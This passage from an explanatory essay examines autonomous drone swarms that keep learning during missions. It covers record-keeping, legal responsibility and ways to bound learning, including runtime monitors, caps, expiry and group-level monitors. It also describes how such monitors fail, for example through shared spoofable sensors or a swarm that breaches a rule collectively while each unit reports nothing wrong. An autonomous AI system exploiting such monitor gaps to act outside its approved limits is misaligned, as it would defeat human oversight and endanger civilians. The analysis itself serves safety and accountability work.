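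Nobody can rebuild a model from its hash, so if the unit burned, the hash shows that a particular version existed but not how it behaved. Engineers might recreate the version by repeating every step of its learning from the launch model, then use the hash to check the result. They would need every training example in the right order and any random numbers the software used. Even then, a different computer may round its calculations slightly differently. The recreated model might behave almost identically, but its hash would not match, and a hash does not show how close two files are.

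The unit could instead record only the parameters that each update changed. If an update changes 1% of them, the record holds 100,000 new values. At 2 bytes for each value and 4 bytes for its position, the record takes 600 kilobytes, which the link can send in 48 seconds. To recover version 15, engineers apply the first fifteen records to the launch model in order. If one record is missing, they may be unable to recover any later version exactly, so the unit needs to save a complete copy from time to time. This method saves little space when an update changes nearly every parameter, as ordinary training often does. Leaving out the smallest changes would save space, but the reconstructed model's output might then fall just below a threshold that the real model's output had crossed.

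The simplest learning rules need far less recorded data to audit. For the tally in the earlier examples, an investigator can reconstruct every estimate from the starting counts and a list of labelled losses, which might fit on a page. An army that wants an auditable swarm therefore has a reason to choose a simple learning rule, even if a neural network would perform better.

### Suppliers' audit trails

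Suppliers already advertise record-keeping for models that change. *Scaleout Systems AB*, a company profile on the website of SOFF, Sweden's defence industry association, claims that Scaleout's platform offers "an immutable audit trail across every node". Immutable means that nobody can alter entries once they are written, which is valuable because an investigator may have good reason to suspect that someone has edited the records.

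But a record that cannot be altered can still be incomplete, for example if the software never logged that an expected message failed to arrive. Scaleout's profile does not say what the audit trail contains, how long entries are kept, or what happens to entries a drone has not sent when it is destroyed. It claims that models keep running when the connection fails and that the platform can adapt a model to each node. Both features would make a complete trail harder to keep, because disconnected nodes have to store their own records and each may have a different model.

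The claim is more plausible for the procedure Scaleout's chief executive has described, in which ground computers retrain the models and an operator approves each version. Those computers can keep every version and approval, and the enemy is less likely to destroy them. If the units learn on board during a mission, a buyer would want to see a test in which engineers destroyed or disconnected several units and then tried to reconstruct a decision those units had made.

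Official record-keeping also focuses on work done on the ground. According to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*, a Pentagon instruction that took effect on 8 September 2026 requires software teams to record the models, versions and significant datasets they use to generate or test software. An investigator could use such records to trace the version a swarm took off with. But the rule concerns developers who use AI to write programs, and does not address weapons that change their own models in flight.

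Some programmes may not have decided who will monitor a system once it is in use. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a survey by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. The office asked ten officials about ten military AI projects, including some that identify targets. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their projects after deployment, although Pentagon guidelines encourage this. The survey covered only ten of more than 300 projects, and some of the ten were at an early stage. But a team that has not planned for monitoring has probably not planned to keep the records that monitoring would produce.

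Approvals may exist but remain secret. The Pentagon told DefenseScoop (2023) that it could not comment on how the review process in Directive 3000.09 applied to any particular weapon. A military investigator with the right clearance might be able to find out who approved a swarm, but a court in another country or the family of the van's driver probably could not.

### Responsibility for what a swarm learned

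Criminal law usually requires proof of what a person knew or intended. A commander who launched a tested and approved swarm may not have known that it would learn to treat silence as a sign of attack. The developers did not choose the van, and courts cannot try software. Some philosophers call this a responsibility gap, and opponents of autonomous weapons argue that armies should not use weapons that create one.

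Others think the gap disappears if responsibility attaches to the decision to use force. An article in War on the Rocks, a defence commentary website, argues that the phrase "in the loop" falsely implies continuous human oversight, which even conventional weapons lack. It emphasises the accountability of the people who authorise force before a weapon is deployed. A gunner cannot call back a shell but is still responsible for firing it. By the same reasoning, a commander who launches a swarm knowing that it may lose contact and keep learning is responsible for taking that risk.

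The comparison with a shell works well for loss of contact but less well for learning, because a shell's response to its surroundings does not change in flight. Holland Michel's point about inevitable but unforeseeable failures applies here. The commander could not have predicted that the swarm would attack this van for this reason, but could have predicted that a learning swarm would sometimes make mistakes. It is therefore fair to hold the commander responsible for the choice of area, duration and target types, which determined how much harm an unpredictable mistake could do. It is harder to justify treating the commander as though they had ordered the attack on the van.

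Governments broadly agree that a human must be responsible. The Cove, an Australian Army website, compares several standards, including NATO's principle that "clear human responsibility shall apply" and Britain's "appropriate human oversight". *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that a defence bill approved by a US Senate committee in June emphasises ultimate human responsibility while urging the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of these technologies. Such principles rule out blaming the machine but do not settle how to divide responsibility among the commander, the developers and the officials who approved the weapon.

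That division of blame depends on what went wrong, which investigators need records to establish. If the log shows that the software counted one ambush as six separate attacks, the developers and the testers who should have caught the error are mainly at fault. If it shows that the commander extended the mission after a warning that the swarm was behaving strangely, the commander bears more of the blame. If officials fielded the swarm without the required tests or legal review, they and their government bear more of it. Without the log, each party can plausibly blame the others.

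The Pentagon's new software instruction makes developers fully accountable for code that they generate with AI, and requires a person to review and approve AI-generated changes to safety-critical functions. A swarm that updates itself in flight may change such a function without human review. Developers could argue that the swarm learned its response from the battlefield, not from their code. But if the Pentagon applied the same standard to in-flight updates, developers would be accountable for the learning rule as well as for the version they delivered.

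A state's responsibility depends less on individual fault. Under international law, a state is generally responsible for what its armed forces do, and wreckage may be enough to identify whose weapon hit the van. But the state can argue that the attack was a reasonable mistake made after proper precautions. Investigators would need the records to check this claim, and the state they are investigating may be the one that holds them.

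If missing records always protected the owner of the weapon, armies would have little reason to keep good logs. Some courts handle a similar problem by assuming that missing evidence that a party should have kept would have counted against it. An investigator could make the same assumption about an army that never stored the model versions or deleted them after the mission, but this would be unfair to an army that kept careful records on board, transmitted as much as the link could carry, and then lost the unit to enemy fire.

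## Limits on learning and what they cost

A military that wants some of the benefits of online learning can restrict when the software learns, how much it may change, or which parts of the weapon the learning affects. Each restriction keeps the swarm closer to the version that people tested and reviewed, but also prevents some useful adaptation.

### Freezing the model in flight

The strictest limit is to fix the model for the whole mission and approve new versions only on the ground. Hellander described this procedure for Scaleout. He told TechRadar that a disconnected machine keeps running its last approved model and stores its detections until the link returns. He wants loss of contact to be "a designed operating state with explicit limits".

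Freezing the software would have prevented the case at the start, in which the survivors' software learned within half an hour to link silence with attack. Engineers could still train the same mistake into the next version if the recordings were mislabeled, but testers might catch it by testing that version with harmless silences before it flew.

There is reasonable evidence that testing and retraining on the ground can remove faults. *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (Fremont, Chiu and colleagues, 2020) describes tests of an experimental Boeing system that uses a neural network to steer an aircraft along a runway. The researchers used software to search a flight simulator for situations in which the system failed, worked out the causes, and retrained the network. This eliminated several kinds of failure and improved overall performance. The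 aircraft was unarmed and nobody was trying to deceive it, so a weapon might benefit less.

The main drawback of freezing a model is that it can be out of date. In the earlier example, a swarm that flew from farmland into hills treated a silence as 64% likely to mean an attack when the correct figure was 23%. Testers could have found this error beforehand by simulating hills, but a frozen swarm can't correct the error until it lands.

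### Learning to steer but not to choose targets

An autonomous weapon's software usually has several parts, and designers can choose which receive a learned estimate. They could let the estimated probability of attack influence the route but keep it out of the part that ranks targets. In the earlier example of the parked van, the probability that it was hostile would then stay at 0.8, below the limit of 0.9, whatever the software had learned about silence.

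Engineers can inspect the code to confirm that no data pass from the part that learns routes to the part that selects targets, which is much easier than predicting what a neural network would do with the data. But the route still determines what the camera sees. Suppose the image detector mistakes one bus in a hundred for a troop carrier, and the swarm learns a detour over a main road, so it passes 20 buses per mission instead of 2. The expected number of mistakes per mission rises from 0.02 to 0.2, even though the detector and the attack rules have not changed.

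The case for keeping learning out of target selection rests mostly on reasoning about the design. Flights such as the XQ-58's show that learned software can steer an aircraft, but they did not test whether this limit protects anyone on the ground.

### Allowing only greater restraint

Another approach lets learning make the swarm more cautious than the reviewed version but never less, in line with Boothby's legal distinction. One way to do this is to require two models to agree before every attack. The reviewed model stays frozen, and the other keeps learning. In any given situation, the learning model can block an attack that the reviewed model would allow, but can't add one.

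Some proposals for protecting civilians already have this one-way form. *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm* (Lewis and Ilachinski, 2022), a study from the Center for Naval Analyses, an American research organisation, suggests software that warns operators when people enter a target area. Other software would warn that a tracked vehicle may no longer be the one first identified, or that a building carries a protected symbol such as a red cross. A frozen model could do all three tasks. The study reports that Australian forces have tried the symbol warning in field experiments, but it offers the ideas as starting points and does not measure how much harm they prevent.

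The limit has drawbacks even when it works. If the reviewed model is too cautious, learning can't correct it. False alarms can also train the second model to block attacks it should allow, and the swarm may be of little use until later experience corrects the error. An opponent could also provoke caution on purpose. Lewis and Ilachinski note that a protected symbol may be a ruse to deter attack.

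For many behaviours, it is also unclear which change is more restrained. Holding fire is more restrained than attacking, but there is no such difference between turning left and turning right. A unit that transmits less may look cautious, but it is harder to supervise. The limit therefore suits the decision to attack much better than it suits movement or communication.

### Capping the change

A cap limits how far learning can move the software from the reviewed version, in either direction. In the counting example, reviewers approved an estimate of 0.2, meaning that attacks cause one silence in five. An ambush that the software counted as six separate attacks raised the estimate to 0.5, enough to make the units respond to every silence. With a cap of 0.1, the same ambush raises the estimate only to 0.3, so the units behave as before and the counting error does no immediate harm.

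But the cap also applies when the software is right. If the enemy has begun a campaign and attacks now cause half of all silences, the swarm still uses 0.3 and does not respond. The table shows what happens in 100 silences if the estimate stays at its new value.

| | Attacks cause 20 of 100 silences | Attacks cause 50 of 100 silences |
|---|---|---|
| No cap: estimate 0.5, responds | 80 false alarms | 50 false alarms |
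| Cap: estimate 0.3, does not respond | 20 attacks unanswered | 50 attacks unanswered |

Which row is better depends on what the units do in response. If they only change radio frequency, 80 false alarms may be acceptable if it means answering 20 attacks. If they fly armed detours over villages, it may be better to leave even 50 attacks unanswered.

Reviewers have to apply the cap to the total change from the version they approved, because small updates add up. The cap also has to be below the action threshold, since a maximum of 0.3 would not stop units from responding at 0.25.

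If each unit's estimate is capped, the shared estimate also stays within the cap, because an average can't exceed its largest input. In the earlier ten-unit example, one ambushed unit with an estimate of 0.9 raised the shared estimate from 0.2 to 0.48. If that unit's estimate were capped at 0.3, the shared estimate would be (60 × 0.3 + 90 × 0.2) / 150 = 0.24.

Caps work less well on a neural network. Engineers can limit how far each parameter moves, but a small movement may still change the network's choice in some situations. They can instead compare the old and new networks' outputs on a set of test situations, though that covers only the situations in the set. A third option is to cap the learned part's influence on the machine. Cao, Mao and colleagues (2024), in *Simplex-enabled Safe Continual Learning Machine*, did this with a robot whose commands were the sum of a neural network's output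 and the output of a fixed formula based on the robot's physics. The designers set the range allowed for the network's output.

### How a runtime monitor works

A runtime monitor is a separate, fixed component that checks behaviour during operation and can override the learned policy. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021), a tutorial, describes it as a filter between the main controller and the machine. In the best-known design, called Simplex, a simple controller that engineers have verified stands ready to take over from a more capable one that they have not. The monitor repeats the same steps many times a second:

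1. The learned policy proposes a command, such as a turn to the left.
2. The monitor reads the aircraft's position, speed and other measurements.
3. It predicts what would happen if the fallback controller took over now.
4. If the fallback could still keep the aircraft within its limits, the proposed command goes through.
5. If the margin has almost gone, the fallback takes control. Some designs blend the two commands gradually instead of switching.
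6. When the margin has recovered, the learned policy gets control back.

The prediction in the third step matters because an aircraft can't stop instantly at a boundary. Suppose a drone flies at 20 metres a second, needs 150 metres to turn round, and has a monitor that checks its position every half second. The drone can travel 10 metres between checks, so the monitor has to trigger the fallback once a check finds the drone within 160 metres of the boundary.

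The monitor does not depend on what the policy has learned, so it can work as well after a thousand updates as after one, which makes it very attractive for certification. *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020), a presentation from the aerospace company Collins, discusses an industry standard for bounding the behaviour of uncrewed aircraft. The standard's developers hoped that regulators would eventually accept a good enough monitor instead of recertifying the aircraft whenever the complex software being monitored changed.

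A monitor can enforce only limits that engineers have expressed as measurable quantities. For example, it can keep a unit inside its search area, above a minimum altitude and away from its neighbours. It can't enforce a rule against mistaking a harmless silence for an attack unless it can detect what caused the silence. Otherwise, a swarm could learn to make this mistake without triggering its monitors.

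Deciding when the fallback takes over is also a compromise. *Runtime Safety Assurance Using Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes a trade-off between safety and efficiency, because a very cautious monitor interrupts flights that would have been fine. Miller, Zeitler and colleagues (2023), in *Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning*, write that existing designs are overly conservative and can, in principle, also allow safety violations. In simulation, their method let the experimental controller fly more of the time while still guaranteeing safety.

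### Flight tests on a modified F-16

The most thorough aviation test discussed here took place at Edwards Air Force Base in California in September 2024. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, fitted a monitor called Guardrails to the X-62 VISTA, a modified F-16 fighter. Its fallback was a level 180-degree turn, and it mixed the pilot's command with the fallback's:

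command = (1 − λ) × pilot + λ × fallback, where λ = e^(−βh)

Here h is the smallest margin that would remain during the fallback manoeuvre, and β sets how sharply control shifts to the fallback as h shrinks. If β were 1, for example, the fallback would have 14% of the control at a margin of 2, 61% at a margin of 0.5, and all of it at a margin of zero.

The team ran fourteen tests over five flights, and pilots deliberately tried to break the limits. In the altitude test, a pilot tried to climb above a ceiling of 22,700 feet and then to descend below a floor of 18,700 feet. In another, the pilot kept trying to bank into forbidden airspace while Guardrails held the aircraft parallel to the boundary. Singletary and colleagues report that all fourteen tests succeeded and that the altitude and airspace limits held throughout.

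There were smaller problems. The force on the pilot briefly exceeded the 4 g limit by a fraction of a g because the monitor's model of how the aircraft's controls respond was too simple. When the pilot pushed against an altitude limit, the aircraft bobbed up and down as control shifted back and forth. Guardrails also began intervening relatively far above the altitude floor.

This is good evidence that a monitor can enforce physical limits even when someone is trying to break them. In the tests, however, the monitor supervised a human pilot rather than software that was learning. If the tests were random trials, fourteen successes would still be compatible with a failure rate of up to about 19%, so confidence in the system depends heavily on the mathematical proof, which assumes an accurate model of the aircraft. Singletary co-founded a company that develops this kind of safety software.

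The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), a simpler system similar to the monitor, has long been in service. It predicts when an F-16 is about to hit the ground, rolls it level and pulls it up. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, a page from the aircraft's manufacturer, reports 12 saves and 13 pilots' lives saved. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* reports 11 aircraft and 12 pilots saved since September 2014. The system works so well partly because hitting the ground is always wrong and the system has data on where the ground is. No particular response by a swarm to silence is always wrong, and a monitor has no comparable data for judging the response.

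### A robot that kept learning

Cao and colleagues studied online learning more directly, using a four-legged robot that kept learning as it walked. They trained its policy in a simulator to walk at 0.6 metres a second, then gave the real robot a target speed of 0.35 metres a second and set limits on its height, speed and direction. They compared three forms of the policy: frozen, learning without a monitor, and learning with a fallback controller that took over when the robot neared the limits.

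Cao and colleagues report that neither the frozen policy nor unmonitored learning reliably kept the robot safe, even after the unmonitored version had practised for 20 runs of 15 seconds. With the fallback, the robot stayed within its limits from the first run. In a second experiment, a simulated cart had to balance a pole with friction outside the range used in training. Of the three versions, only the monitored one stayed within the safe range.

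The fallback also acted as a teacher. Whenever it took over, the software replaced the policy's unsafe commands in the training data with the fallback's safe ones. The researchers turned the fallback off during the twentieth run and report that the policy had learned to walk safely by then. *Real-DRL* (2025) describes a similar pairing of learner and teacher, tested on a real robot and in simulation. The method also adjusts which training examples are used so that rare, dangerous situations are not lost among ordinary ones.

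These experiments show that learning in operation can be safe under good conditions. The walking robot's safety guarantee assumes a limit on the error in the fallback's model of the robot. The published comparison consists mainly of plotted runs and videos, with no failure rate over many trials. The robot also had a teacher that could determine a safe step from physics. A swarm has no such teacher when contact is lost, because the right response may be unknown until the cause is clear. If the swarm's fallback were to fly home, a policy that learned from it would learn to fly home too.

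### Monitors that share a fault

A monitor that uses the same sensors as the policy can make the same mistake. If a jammer or a deceptive signal shifts a drone's satellite position reading by three kilometres, the policy may fly the drone out of its permitted area while the monitor calculates that it is still inside.

As a hypothetical example, suppose the policy goes wrong in one flight in 100 and the monitor misses one error in 100. If the two failures are independent, both happen in one flight in 10,000. But if the policy and monitor share a position receiver whose errors make both fail in one flight in 500, these dangerous double failures are at least 20 times as common.

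Cofer describes a demonstration designed to avoid this. A neural network used camera images to keep an aircraft on the centre line of a runway. One monitor checked the aircraft's position by satellite navigation, a second used conventional image processing, and a third used acceleration measurements. The system relied on whichever had the highest confidence and ordered the aircraft to continue, slow down or halt. The team deliberately trained the network only on morning images and ran it in the afternoon, and the monitors intervened to keep the aircraft safe. The presentation gives no count of failures.

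Even these monitors were not fully independent. The conventional image processing and the network both used a camera, so fog could affect both. The acceleration-based monitor needed a starting position from one of the others, and any error in that position would carry over. Cofer also asks whether engineers can build monitors and fallbacks that are simpler to verify than the learned software. For runway steering they probably can. But a monitor that detected whether a neighbour was under attack would have to solve much the same problem as the policy it supervised.

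### Expiry and rollback

An update can also have a time limit. In the counting example, the six entries from the ambush could expire after an hour, which would return the estimate from 8/16 to 2/10. Without expiry, that would take 24 harmless losses. Expiry requires only a clock, so it works without a radio link. Rollback, which restores a stored earlier version, can act sooner than expiry, but only if a person or a monitor detects a problem.

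Both limit how long a wrong lesson lasts, but the swarm can still act on it in the meantime. They also discard correct lessons, so an enemy who attacked every ninety minutes would always face a swarm that had lost what it learned from the previous attack.

Units that share records can keep an entry past its expiry time. Suppose entries expire after an hour, an ambush happens at 14:00, and the unit that recorded it sends its count to a neighbour at 14:50. If the neighbour's software dates the entry from its arrival, the neighbour keeps it until 15:50 and may send it back at 15:40, after the first unit's copy has expired. The two could keep the ambush in their records all day. With a simple count, software can prevent this by attaching the original event's time to every entry. With a neural network, averaging mixes the effects of many events into the same parameters, so the safest course may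 be to restore the whole reviewed model and lose the useful learning too. This argument rests mainly on arithmetic, because none of the robot or aircraft tests described above measured the effect of expiry.

### Units within limits, a group outside them

Twelve units can each obey their own limits and still behave unacceptably together. In the earlier model, where one unit's silence can lead its neighbours to go silent, alarms always died out if each of a silent unit's four neighbours had less than a 25% chance of reacting, so a limit of 20% per unit would be safe. But if the units flew closer together and each had six neighbours, one silence would cause 1.2 more on average at the same 20% limit, enough to set off a chain through the swarm. Reviewers therefore can't choose a safe limit for one unit without knowing how the others will be arranged.

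*Mission-Level Runtime Assurance for LLM-Assisted ISR Swarms over a Verification-Aware Fabric* (Kekatos, Ioannou and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated reconnaissance swarm that broke a mission rule as a group even though every vehicle stayed within its own limits. The monitors on the individual vehicles reported nothing wrong, but a monitor that combined their reports detected the breach.

A group monitor needs those reports to arrive. In the simulation, an ordinary central monitor sometimes gave the all-clear because evidence of a breach was missing. Kekatos and colleagues' version marked such cases as "unknown" and gave no false all-clears. That version assumes that a vehicle may fall silent but will not send false reports. Someone has to decide what the swarm does when the answer is "unknown". If it stops, an opponent can halt it by jamming, and if it carries on, the group limit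 is not enforced when contact is poor.

Some group properties follow from limits on each unit. Mehmood, Stoller and colleagues (2020), in *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems*, gave every member of a group its own monitor and proved that the whole group stays safe if each member does. They tested the design on ground rovers, a small electricity grid and flocks that had to avoid collisions. The approach suits collision avoidance because collisions happen between neighbours, so if every unit keeps its distance from those around it, there are none anywhere in the group. But a unit cannot work out the total number of drones over a village from its distance to the next one.

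A more recent proposal, *A Safety-Driven Architectural Framework for Fail-Operational Drone Swarms in Critical Missions* (2026), treats the software that coordinates a swarm as untrusted and connects it to an isolated safety monitor on each drone. This would help contain a bad group decision if the decision made a drone breach a limit that its own monitor could measure.

### The case for learning during missions

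Supporters of learning in flight argue that opponents change their methods faster than engineers can update models on the ground. Porter and colleagues want testers to compare these two speeds. They write that the outcome will at first depend on the speed of industry, but in time may depend on how flexibly a system can behave in use. Cybenko and Hallman go further and argue for adaptation within a single engagement.

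The fighting in Ukraine supports the claim that conditions change quickly, and companies there retrain image models to keep up. But they retrain the models on the ground, so this is better evidence of a need for frequent updates than of a need for updates in flight.

In a hypothetical case where an opponent changes methods every 14 days and a new model takes two days to train and approve, the swarm is out of date about 14% of the time. If training and approval take ten days, it is out of date about 71% of the time. Learning in flight could cut either figure sharply, but so could faster approval. Retraining on the ground always comes too late only if the opponent changes methods within a single mission, and there is little public evidence on how often that happens.

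The second argument for learning in flight is that a frozen model that misidentifies civilians will repeat the mistake until someone replaces it. Lewis and Ilachinski draw on several thousand incidents of civilian harm and point out that a precise weapon does not protect civilians when its users mistake them for a military target. Their study is strong evidence that misidentification kills people, but much weaker evidence for learning in flight, because it does not compare learning weapons with frozen ones. To correct a misidentification, a swarm would have to discover during the mission that it had attacked the wrong target, and it would often have no reliable way to do so.

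### The case for forbidding it in weapons

Opponents of learning in flight argue that it is hard to know how a swarm has changed. Testers can examine only a few of its possible learning histories, its labels may be wrong, and an enemy can influence its experience. Each claim has good support from testing guidance, measurements of jamming detectors or simple arithmetic. Hellander also warns about uncontrolled retraining in mid-mission, although his company sells retraining on the ground and so has a reason to prefer it. The prediction that a swarm learning in flight would harm civilians is less certain, since there is no public record of one in combat.

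Both sides can cite the walking robot. The frozen policy was unreliable outside its training conditions, as supporters of learning would expect, and so was the policy that learned without a monitor, as opponents would expect. The version that worked combined learning with a fallback that gave the right answer. Supporters would have to show that a weapon can have an equivalent fallback. That is plausible for walking or staying inside a boundary, but nobody has yet demonstrated it for deciding why a neighbour has gone silent.

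A ban on online learning that applied only to armed units would preserve some of the benefits of learning. An unarmed scout could learn in flight which valleys block radio signals, and engineers could check that lesson on the ground before giving it to armed units. The scout's mistakes might still lead to a lost aircraft or a failed mission, but they could not cause it to attack anyone. The armed units would have to wait for the lesson, and in a fast-moving battle some might be lost before it arrived.
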